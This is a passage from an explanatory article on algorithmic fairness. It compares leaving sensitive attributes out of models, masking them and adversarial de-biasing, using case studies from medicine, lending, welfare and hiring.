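The first two columns give false negative rates and the last two give false positive rates. Without race, the model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among white patients. Including race reduced those misses but caused more false alarms for minority patients. The gap between the highest and lowest group false positive rates grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points.

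Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, but the percentages are based on small numbers of patients. About 76 of the 554 Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the drop in the share of recurrences missed, from 8.3% to 7.0%, amounts to roughly one person. Among white patients, including race led to about ten more missed recurrences. The overall share missed hardly changed (7.2% without race and 7.3% with it), so including race mainly affected whose recurrences the model missed.

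An input used for every group can also be recorded less reliably for one of them. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two models of colorectal cancer risk, one that omits race and one that lets family history count differently for Black participants. It reports that the adjustment made up for differences in data quality and increased the share of Black participants in the group eligible for screening.

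### Loans priced without race or gender

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019, in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or gender. If its risk estimates had been accurate, loans to different groups should have earned similar returns.

Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk compared with men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%, so Black borrowers paid relatively little for their level of risk. The platform's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans cannot explain these gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups and their loans should have been slightly more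 profitable than average.

The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own unaware model on the same inputs. The model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The platform's actual interest rates fit the same pattern. Among borrowers charged the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

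Adding race and gender corrected both errors, although the AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. The researchers estimate that the model with these attributes would have raised the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points and lowered it for Black applicants by 3 points. It would have raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points. Removing the attributes thus harmed women and benefited Black borrowers, at least if default risk is the right standard for a fair price.

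The cause of the errors is less certain. They may arise because some borrowers can turn to family or friends for money in a crisis, which a loan application does not record. The audit had to estimate race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Because it covered only loans that the platform had made, it could not detect unfair rejections.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, found a similar harm to women when they used public data from the lender Home Credit to simulate lending under different rules about the use of gender. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, a summary by one of the researchers, excluding gender increased the gap between men and women in positive predictive value (here, the share of approved applicants who would repay) by nearly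 2.8 times and cut profits by about 0.25%. The summary explains that women repay more reliably than men with the same work experience, but most past borrowers were men, so a model without gender underrates women. This resembles the case of the risk score that overstated women's reoffending.

Kelley and colleagues attribute the disparity in traditional statistical models to omitted-variable bias, the distortion in the wage example. They found a different cause in machine-learning models, whose developers often construct many candidate inputs and keep those that improve the predictions. Without gender, this process produced different inputs, and the resulting model treated women worse. The formula for linear models does not capture this effect because it assumes that the other inputs stay the same.

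The lending data also show that a model may not use a proxy even when one is available. The other inputs could predict gender with up to 91% accuracy, and adding that prediction to the lending model reduced the disparity by almost 70%. The unaware model had the same inputs but had not combined them in this way. A model trained to predict default won't necessarily learn to predict gender as a step towards it.

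### When the label was the problem

In other cases, the main problem was what the model had learned to predict. A commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra help did not use race as an input. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) showed that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness, but less money was spent on Black patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

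Including race in this algorithm would probably have made the bias worse. If Black patients cost less to treat than equally sick white patients, race helps to predict cost, and a model that used it would give Black patients even lower scores. The cancer models differ because their labels recorded the disease itself.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is an older and less well-documented case. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the company removed names and gender from CVs, but the tool still discriminated against women because it had learned from data on a mostly male workforce. Amazon discovered this before using the tool on real applicants. The case illustrates how proxies and biased labels can combine, but the account gives no figures for how much difference removing gender made.

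Amsterdam's experience is much better documented. The city developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, which could involve requests for bank statements or home visits. None of the model's 15 inputs explicitly recorded gender, ethnic background or other protected characteristics. They included information about housing, income, assets and past benefits, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry. The city trained the model on past investigations and acknowledged that its staff had labelled these partly by subjective judgement.

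Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

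The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones were labeled as warranting investigation. As with COMPAS, an imperfect model cannot equalize all of these measures when base rates differ. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the 60% is too high.

The source of the model's skew is unclear. The program at St George's copied the prejudice of its staff, but this model may not have, because non-Dutch applicants seem to have been less likely than Dutch applicants to face a mistaken investigation under the old process. No version of the model that used nationality exists for comparison, so it is also unknown whether leaving nationality out made the skew better or worse.

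The city then used data on nationality to reweight the training examples. Among applications that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others, and it did the reverse among the rest. In tests, this almost eliminated the difference in wrongful flags between the two groups. But when the city used the model on all new applications in the summer of 2023, the skew reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model led to more investigations while barely improving the chance of finding an application that warranted one, and the city shelved the project in November 2023.

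## When does leaving the attribute out help?

Much of the evidence against unawareness comes from systems that drew attention because something had gone wrong, so a more systematic comparison gives a better picture. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) trained pairs of models, one with the sensitive attribute and one without, on three tasks. Two tasks used US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and whether they have a job, with sex or race as the sensitive attribute. The third used Swiss records to predict whether an unemployed person would work for at least six of the next 24 months, with gender or citizenship as the attribute. For each task they tried logistic regression and boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees.

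Removing the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes accuracy rose. The gap in selection rates shrank by roughly 15 to 80%, with a reduction of around 20% for race in the census data and about 80% for sex. Removing r from the example population also cut the gap almost in half and reduced accuracy only a little.

### How a threshold widens a gap

An aware model with accurate scores can still produce a wider gap than the one in the data. Suppose every man has a 55% chance of success and every woman a 45% chance. An employer who selects everyone above 50% hires all the men and none of the women, so a 10-point difference in chances becomes a 100-point difference in selection rates. The effect is smaller in the example population, where base rates differ by 26 points and the aware employer's selection rates differ by 42.

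Logistic regression can make this worse. It converts a weighted sum of the inputs, z, into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Group membership shifts z by the same amount for everyone, but the effect on p is greatest around 50%, where the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), is largest. In Höltgen and Oliver's example, a group bonus of 0.75 raises a 90% chance to 95% but a 50% chance to 68%. With a cutoff of 50%, everyone in the favoured group who scores between 50% and 68% then has a counterpart in the other group whom the model rejects despite identical qualifications.

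A model that uses the attribute fits one coefficient for it to the whole population, and that coefficient can be too large near the decision threshold. Höltgen and Oliver predicted income in New York from education and sex alone. The model that used sex selected men with an associate's degree but required a master's degree of women, and around the threshold it overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's. When sex was left out, men's selection rate fell from 47.7% to 38.9% and women's rose from 21.2% to 44.9%, while accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%. Women's selection rate was then higher than men's because more of them had advanced degrees.

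The coefficient can't be the whole explanation, since boosted trees have no such coefficient and showed the largest reduction for sex in the US employment data. A more general reason is that changing decisions near the threshold has little effect on accuracy. If 100 people each have a 55% chance of success, selecting them all gets 55 decisions right and rejecting them all gets 45 right. Suppose such people make up 5% of the population and all belong to a group that makes up half of it. Rejecting them then lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point but lowers their group's selection rate by 10 points. Researchers use "model multiplicity" to mean the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but treat people differently.

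### What the selection gap leaves out

By the same arithmetic, a 1% loss of overall accuracy could be a loss of about 10% for Black people if they bore all of it, because they made up about a tenth of the census income data that Höltgen and Oliver used for race. The comparison reports overall accuracy and the gap in selection rates but not each group's error rates, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

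A harmful change can improve demographic parity. Removing race from the breast cancer model brought Black and Asian women's scores closer together, but only by making the scores less accurate for both groups.

Höltgen and Oliver's practical case has a similar limit. Austria's employment service developed a model that sorted job seekers by risk of long-term unemployment and reserved expensive training for those at medium risk. A published version counted being a woman against an applicant, and counted care duties against women only. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the high-risk group, which got no training. Defenders said the scores reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver could not get the Austrian data, so they approximated the system with the Swiss records, treating anyone with less than a 25% chance of finding sufficient work as high-risk.

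| Model | Men judged high-risk | Women judged high-risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

If gender is left out, fewer women and slightly more men would lose access to training. The models rank people's job prospects about as well without it, which is a good argument against the claim that they needed gender to be accurate. But the AUC does not measure who would benefit from training, and the Austrian design simply assumed that people at medium risk would benefit most.

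### When removal works

Leaving the attribute out helps only if its proxies are weak and a model that included it would penalize membership in the disadvantaged group. Both conditions follow from the omitted-variable formula for linear models. The labels must also be reliable, and the attribute should add little information about what the other inputs mean, unlike race in the car insurance example. If the attribute adds no information, removing it hardly changes the predictions, but it does satisfy people who object to its use on principle.

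*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) states that leaving out a proxy, such as a name, is enough to end its influence if no chain of arrows in the causal graph leads from it to another input. But if earlier employers turned away applicants with foreign-sounding names, the name has affected the work experience on the CV and still influences the prediction through it. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proposes keeping the proxy in that case and giving it a weight that cancels the indirect effect. If experience x rises by α for each unit of a proxy p, and the prediction is ax + bp, then changing p by one unit changes the prediction by aα + b. Setting b = −aα makes this zero. The developer has to know α, which a correlation between names and experience isn't enough to establish.

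Few developers will know in advance whether all these conditions hold. Höltgen and Oliver recommend building the model both with and without the attribute where possible and comparing the two. This requires collecting the attribute, even if the final model leaves it out.

### Race in the kidney equation

Removing an attribute has been tested on a large scale in medicine. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A high level suggests poor filtering, but having more muscle also raises it. A widely used equation published in 1999 included race, on the grounds that Black people had more muscle on average. It raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%, and its 2009 replacement used a smaller increase of 16%.

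In the United States, doctors may refer patients for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to about 20. The 2009 equation gave a Black patient an estimate of 20.9, too high to qualify, when anyone else with the same creatinine, age and sex would have got 18. A Black patient qualified only once the estimate without the race adjustment fell to 17.2. Removing race from the equation looked promising because including it directly delayed care, and the other inputs were unlikely to reveal a patient's race.

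A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended dropping race in 2021, and researchers refitted the equation without it. From July 2022 the national transplant network prohibited race-based estimates for listing patients. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost under the old equation, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026).

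More than 21,000 candidates received such credits, typically of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, according to *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a summary by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the rate rose right after the change and then levelled off. UNOS (2024), which runs the waiting list, found in its official monitoring that the share of kidneys going to Black recipients rose by 1.8 percentage points.

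Unawareness does not explain all of these gains. Hospitals used race, which the new equation leaves out, to find the patients whom the old equation had delayed. The remedy also depended on old blood tests. At the Chicago transplant centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients got waiting time back, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records.

The new equation has made less difference to decisions that don't depend on this cut-off. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that, among 21,617 people in Amsterdam, the equation lowered estimates of kidney function for those of African descent and identified somewhat more kidney disease among them, but left estimates of cardiovascular risk virtually unchanged. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation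 Equations* found minimal effects on diabetes drug dosing and eligibility in 300 Black patients.

People also disagree about whether removing race made the estimates more accurate. Obayemi and colleagues call the claim about muscle mass a misconception, but they report that some critics saw the change as an unscientific concession to racial justice advocates. Transplant numbers cannot settle this because they do not show which equation comes closer to a patient's true kidney function. Better measurements may offer a way out of the dispute. When an equation also used a second blood marker, cystatin C, the adjustment for race shrank to 8% because the marker provided some of the information that race had been used to approximate.

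Medical specialties are still moving toward removing race from clinical tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the new kidney equation unevenly.

The strongest counterexample involves poorly recorded data. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were more likely than white participants to have colorectal cancer, but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by about 74% for white participants but did not raise them for Black participants.

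A model without race has to give family history one weight for everybody. The absence of a family history therefore counts equally as evidence of lower risk in both groups, even though for a Black patient it may only mean that nobody asked. With race included, Black participants made up 74.4% of the half at highest predicted risk, compared with 66.1% without it. Overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may fail to improve predictions, or may worsen disparities, if the model learns from a biased label. The adjustment also does not fix the poor records.

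### Training with the attribute, then neutralising it

A developer can use the attribute during training and ignore it when making decisions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method designed to eliminate proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than a ban on contentious inputs such as postcodes. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, describe a version for yes-or-no decisions, which they call train-then-mask:

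1. Train the most accurate model on all inputs, including the sensitive attribute.
2. Set the attribute to the same value for everyone.
3. Add a constant to all the scores, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible.

The wage example shows the difference from unawareness if it has a second input. Suppose that each year in the job, t, also adds €1 to the hourly wage, and that t is unrelated to education or group. The true equation is then 6 + x + t − 4s. An unaware regression still inflates the value of a year of education to €1.40 but gets the value of t right. Here are two workers from group 1, the group with the €4 penalty:

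| Education | Years in the job | Average wage | Unaware prediction | Trained with s, then s set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 6 | €20 | €21.60 | €24 |
| 15 years | 2 | €19 | €21.80 | €23 |

The unaware model ranks the second worker above the first, although employers pay the first more. Ghili and colleagues treat such a reversal within a group as a sign of latent discrimination, because it arises when other inputs stand in for the missing attribute. The masked model keeps the original order. Its predictions average €2 more than actual wages, and subtracting €2 from each would correct that without changing anyone's rank.

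In the example population, the employer selects exactly the same people with masking as with the unaware model. Once r is fixed, the test score is the only input left, so there are no relative weights to distort, and the most accurate single cut-off is again about −0.39.

Masking can also do more harm than unawareness. It removes all of the group coefficient b₂, so it changes the gap by −b₂, whereas removing the attribute before training changes it by −b₂(1 − R²). In the wage example, masking does better, shrinking the gap from €6 to €2 instead of €2.80. In the insurance example, setting A to 0 in the aware price, 100X − 200A, leaves 100X, so drivers in group 1 pay $200 more than equally careful drivers in group 0, compared with $100 more under the unaware price.

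Ghili and colleagues prove their guarantees for models in which the other inputs combine into a single summary before group membership affects the score. Ordinary logistic regression meets this condition. The colorectal cancer model with race does not, because it weights family history differently in each group. Masking race would mean using one group's weight for everyone, which would bring back the problem that race was included to solve.

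### Finding and adjusting proxies

A developer can also leave the attribute out and then deal with the proxies. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests a simple test: if a model is equally accurate without an input that correlates with sex, the version without it is the less discriminatory alternative. But the model may stay accurate only because other inputs now act as proxies, so the developer should also check whether the gap between men and women has shrunk.

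Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* offers a more exact test and an alternative to deletion. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

The test looks for the value, or range of values, of an input that is most revealing about group membership. If π is the group's share of the population, the test flags the input when the group's share among people with that value reaches

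T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

A value meets the standard if it is at least B times as common among members of the group as among everyone else, so a higher B requires stronger evidence. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half of the population and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. If the threshold were fixed at 95%, a value would have to be about 614 times as common among members of the smaller group as among everyone else.

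Sharma then trains a second model, the adjuster, which uses each person's other inputs to calculate a correction and adds it to their value of the flagged input. Training rewards the adjuster for making the most revealing range less revealing and penalises large corrections. The adjuster needs group data only during training.

In Californian census data, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the population but about 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887. At one setting, the adjuster reduced that 29% share to 16% and avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss from deletion.

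Education was flagged only because Sharma set B at 3 for this illustration; at 19, it would have passed. Many people would also consider education a fair basis for predicting income, and the test can't determine whether it is. The results also don't show whether adjustment narrowed any gap in decisions or error rates.

The test also examines only one input at a time, a limitation that Sharma acknowledges. Weak clues like the visits to Pinterest could each pass the test and still reveal a person's group together. Yeom and colleagues instead searched for such combinations inside a trained model, and *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* presents algorithms that find and remove proxies in trained models.

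## How does adversarial de-biasing work?

Adversarial de-biasing trains a second model, the adversary, to infer the sensitive attribute r from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than chance, training changes the predictor to remove the information that revealed r, whichever inputs it came from, so developers don't have to identify the proxies themselves.

Researchers trained models against each other before anyone used the idea for fairness. The best-known case is the generative adversarial network of 2014, in which one model produces artificial images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied the method to fair classification. *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) used an adversary in particle physics to stop a classifier's output from depending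 on poorly known experimental conditions. The open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 implement the 2018 version by Zhang and colleagues.

### The training loop

Each model has adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss, which measures how bad its estimates are. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of past cases (128 by default in AIF360) and compute the predictor's output ŷ for each person.
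2. Give ŷ to the adversary and compute its estimate of each person's group.
3. Adjust the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss.
4. Adjust the predictor's weights to lower the predictor's loss and raise the adversary's.

The adversary has to keep learning because the predictor keeps changing. It also has to receive the predictor's probability or score rather than its final yes or no, because step 4 depends on how a tiny change in the predictor's weights would affect the adversary's loss. A change that small usually doesn't alter the final answer. The developer can discard the adversary when training ends.

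In the example population, the aware model's score is 0.7u + 0.7r, where u is the test score. The two groups' averages on the model's score are 1.41 standard deviations apart, so the best possible adversary would guess an applicant's group correctly 76% of the time. With the unaware model's score, which depends only on u, the adversary would be right 64% of the time. If training succeeds completely, the adversary will be right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

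### The update rule

Models like these learn by gradient descent. A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast a loss rises as that weight increases, so moving the weights a little way against the gradient lowers the loss. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. In step 4, Zhang and colleagues move the predictor's weights against

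g − projₕ(g) − αh

The first term, g, improves the predictions. The second, projₕ(g), is the part of g that points along h, and subtracting it keeps g from changing the adversary's loss. The third term increases the adversary's loss, and the developer chooses the term's strength, α.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, g = (2, 1) and h = (1, 0). Raising the first weight would increase both losses, while the second weight affects only the predictor's loss. The projection of g onto h is (2, 0). With α = 0.25, the terms have these effects:

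| Rule | Movement of the two weights | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (−2, −1) | −5 | −2 |
| g − αh | (−1.75, −1) | −4.5 | −1.75 |
| g − projₕ(g) | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| g − projₕ(g) − αh | (+0.25, −1) | −0.5 | +0.25 |

In practice the developer multiplies each movement by a small number, the learning rate, and the changes in loss shrink in proportion.

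The second row shows why the projection is needed. The step helps the adversary despite the penalty for doing so, because the gain in accuracy from moving the first weight is larger than the penalty. Without the projection, α would have to be above 2 to prevent this, and that threshold changes from step to step. With the projection, any positive α raises the adversary's loss, at least for small steps, but the predictor improves more slowly at its own task.

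The projection isn't enough without the third term, because it would only keep the predictor from helping the adversary, and information about r already in the output could stay there. Because each batch is a random sample, the gradients are only estimates, so Zhang and colleagues expect that the predictor would probably end up helping the adversary anyway.

Setting α too high causes a different problem. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) points out that predictions made by tossing a coin would satisfy the adversarial constraint perfectly but would be useless.

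### The adversary's inputs determine the fairness measure

If the adversary receives only ŷ, training pushes the predictor towards demographic parity. Without any information about a person, the adversary can still predict their group from the groups' shares of the population. If ŷ is distributed differently in the two groups, a good enough adversary can use it to improve that prediction. ŷ stops helping only when the two distributions are the same, and then any cut-off on ŷ selects the same share of each group.

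If the adversary receives both ŷ and the true label y, training aims at equalized odds. In the example population, 76% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 are good hires, so an adversary that received only y could predict group 1 for every good hire and group 0 for everyone else, and be right 63% of the time. The predictor does not control y, so it can only remove the information ŷ adds about group beyond what y already provides. Once ŷ adds none, good hires have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do bad hires.

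To achieve equality of opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on data from people with the favourable outcome. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested this on census income data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Training the adversary only on high earners did the most to equalize men's and women's true positive rates, while training it only on low earners did the most to equalize their true negative rates.

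Beutel and colleagues also found that the adversary needs less data than the predictor. In most of their tests, knowing the gender of only 500 people, about 1.5% of the training data, significantly affected fairness. The gender balance of the sample mattered more than its size. Equal numbers of men and women worked much better than a sample that matched the data, in which 67% were men.

A developer who uses a toolkit should check which inputs its adversary receives. Fairlearn lets users choose between demographic parity and equalized odds, according to its *Adversarial Mitigation* guide. AIF360's code always passes the true label to the adversary, so a user who wants demographic parity would have to change the code.

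### The job applicants

Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on the example population with an adversary that received only the prediction. The trained score was about

0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6

The aware model added 0.7 for membership of group 1, whereas the de-biased model subtracts 0.6. Group 1's test scores are one point higher on average, so u − r has the same distribution in both groups, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. A score that depends only on u − r therefore contains no information about a person's group.

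The employer selects an applicant if the score is above 0, which means that u − r must be above −1. Applicants therefore need a test score above −1 in group 0 and above 0 in group 1. Each cutoff is 0.71 standard deviations below that group's mean, so the employer selects 76% of each group.

| Model | Group | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of those hired who do well |
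|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0 | 61% | 77% | 45% | 63% |
| | 1 | 84% | 90% | 65% | 81% |
| Adversarial | 0 | 76% | 89% | 63% | 58% |
| | 1 | 76% | 83% | 53% | 83% |

The 23-point gap in selection rates disappears. The gaps in error rates shrink but reverse, so a good worker now has a better chance of a job in group 0 than in group 1. Accuracy falls to 68.7%, compared with 71.3% for the unaware model and 72.1% for the aware one.

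That loss comes from applicants near the bar. An applicant from group 0 who just clears it has a 34% chance of being a good hire, while an applicant from group 1 who just misses it has a 66% chance. The constant in the score is 0.6 because it makes these two chances average 50%, and any other bar that selected equal shares of both groups would lead to more mistakes.

Whether this is fair depends on where group 1's extra point came from. If the point was undeserved in both the test and the performance review, subtracting r recovers each applicant's real score, and everyone faces the same bar of −1. Part of the measured fall in accuracy then comes from bias in the labels, which were taken from the same review. If the point reflects real skill, the employer turns down people from group 1 who are more able than some of the people it hires from group 0.

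### Why the predictor has to see the attribute

The predictor can subtract r only if r is one of its inputs. Suppose its only input were u and its score were au + b. The groups' average scores would differ by a, so the predictor could hide a person's group from the adversary only by setting a to 0. Everyone would then get the same score, and the employer would hire everybody or nobody.

A more flexible model could equalize the selection rates using the test score u alone, but only by defeating the purpose of the test. The two groups' average scores, 0 and 1, are equally far from 0.5. An employer could therefore select the same share of each group by hiring everyone who scored more than a point above or below 0.5, but this would mean hiring the lowest scorers as well as the highest.

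With more inputs, a model that cannot see the attribute can use proxies to estimate it. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show how this affects individuals by simulating a company that had hired purely on work experience. Men had 11 years of experience on average and women had 5. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring, though women's hair was longer on average. The paper then applies a non-adversarial method with the same goal and limitation as adversarial de-biasing. It uses gender during training to equalize hiring rates, but the finished model cannot see gender.

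The resulting model nearly equalized the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old system, while some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs. Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other inputs predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The method turned 43 admissions into rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other details resembled men's.

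Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to meet a given limit on the gap in selection rates is to rank people by an accurate group-aware score and set a separate cutoff for each group. The trained score in the example population does this, with cutoffs at a 34% chance of success for group 0 and 66% for group 1. It therefore avoids the arbitrary effects of hair length, but it treats two applicants with the same test score differently because of their group, which unawareness was meant to prevent.

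### The census experiment of 2018

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on census income data from 1994. The predictor was a logistic regression that estimated whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the sensitive attribute was sex. They wanted equalized odds, so the adversary received the true label as well as the prediction.

The adversary was designed to respond more to decisions than to scores. It could multiply the log-odds of a predicted probability by an adjustable factor, pushing the probability towards 0 or 1. With a factor of 10, for example, 60% becomes 98% and 40% becomes 2%. The adversary could therefore learn to respond mainly to which side of the 50% cut-off a person was on.

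Their first attempts often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by increasing α with the square root of the number of training steps while reducing the learning rate. On 16,281 people whom the model had not seen in training, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women moved close together:

| Measure | Women, ordinary model | Men, ordinary model | Women, de-biased | Men, de-biased |
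|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% |
| Share of "high income" predictions that were correct | 73% | 75% | 51% | 78% |

The remaining differences in error rates between women and men were small enough to be due to chance. But hardly any of the convergence came from recognising more women with high incomes. The de-biased model correctly identified only two more of these women than the ordinary model did, and it wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more women. Among men, it missed 222 more high earners.

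The last row of the table shows that de-biasing also made predictions of high income much less reliable for women. Before de-biasing, these predictions were about equally reliable for both sexes. Chouldechova's equation shows that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable here, because men and women in these data have different base rates. If a lender used the de-biased predictions, more women would get loans, but many of the additional borrowers would have lower incomes than the lender assumed.

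### An adversary inside the network

The early layers of a neural network, called the encoder, turn a person's inputs into a list of numbers called a representation, and the later layers turn the representation into a prediction. Zhang and colleagues attach the adversary to the final output. Edwards and Storkey had earlier attached theirs to the representation, so that one organisation could remove the sensitive attribute from the data before passing it to others, who would build their own models.

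An encoder could defeat such an adversary by giving everyone the same representation. Edwards and Storkey prevent this by training the encoder on a weighted sum of three objectives: a predictor should be able to estimate y from the representation, a decoder should be able to reconstruct the original inputs from it, and the adversary should be unable to infer the sensitive attribute from it. They alternate between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the network.

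Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained the whole network in a single step. They wanted image classifiers to work on new kinds of pictures, so they trained an encoder to hide which collection a picture came from. Between the encoder and the adversary, they placed a gradient reversal layer. This layer passes the representation through unchanged when the network computes its estimates, but multiplies the gradients by −λ when they travel back through it to update the encoder's weights, where λ is a positive number the developer chooses.

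Suppose the adversary's loss would rise if some number in the representation increased. Ordinary training would make the encoder lower that number, which would help the adversary. The reversal layer flips the gradient's sign, so the encoder raises the number instead. The gradient reaches the adversary's weights before the layer reverses it, so the adversary continues to improve.

Beutel and colleagues used this layer for fairness, and *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to a text classifier. In the notation of the update rule, the encoder moves against g − λh, with no projection. The second row of the two-weight example uses this update, and there the step helped the adversary because the penalty was too small.

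### Output or representation?

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, explain why an adversary gives a stronger guarantee when it sees the representation rather than just a predictor's output. Suppose a classifier built from the representation selects 60% of men and 40% of women. An adversary could copy the classifier and guess "man" for everyone selected and "woman" for everyone rejected. It would correctly identify 60% of the men and 60% of the women. Those two rates add up to 120%, compared with 100% for blind guessing, and the 20-point difference equals the gap in selection rates. So if the best adversary can do no better than blind guessing, no classifier built from that representation can have a gap. An adversary that sees only one predictor's output can't rule out a gap in other predictors.

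They tested this on the insurance claims and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with being over 70 as the sensitive attribute. First they trained an encoder using a general measure of illness. Then they froze it and trained ordinary classifiers on its representations to predict ten kinds of insurance claim, with no further attempt at fairness. The gap in error rates between age groups was about 20% smaller on average than with classifiers trained directly on the original data. This approach was the fairest of the five on seven of the ten tasks. An adversary that was given only the first predictor's output did about as well as a simple fairness penalty, which on average made little difference on the new tasks.

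The stronger condition may be unnecessary for a developer who will use only the predictor's output. Louppe and colleagues prove their results for an adversary that sees only the output and note that nothing more is required. Beutel and colleagues warn that removing the attribute from the whole representation may reduce accuracy more. Researchers still take this approach for some tasks. For example, *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing which of several treatments each person should get, attaches its adversary to a hidden layer.

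The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds also matters for representations. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested how much information about the sensitive attribute remained in representations of the census income data by training new models, called probes, to recover it. When the representation was meant to be independent of the attribute overall, probes reached an AUC of only about 0.57, but the AUC was as high as 0.85 among people with the same true outcome. When the representation was meant to be independent of the attribute given the true outcome, the AUC was about 0.62 overall and 0.56 among people with the same outcome.

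## When does adversarial de-biasing succeed, and where does it fall short?
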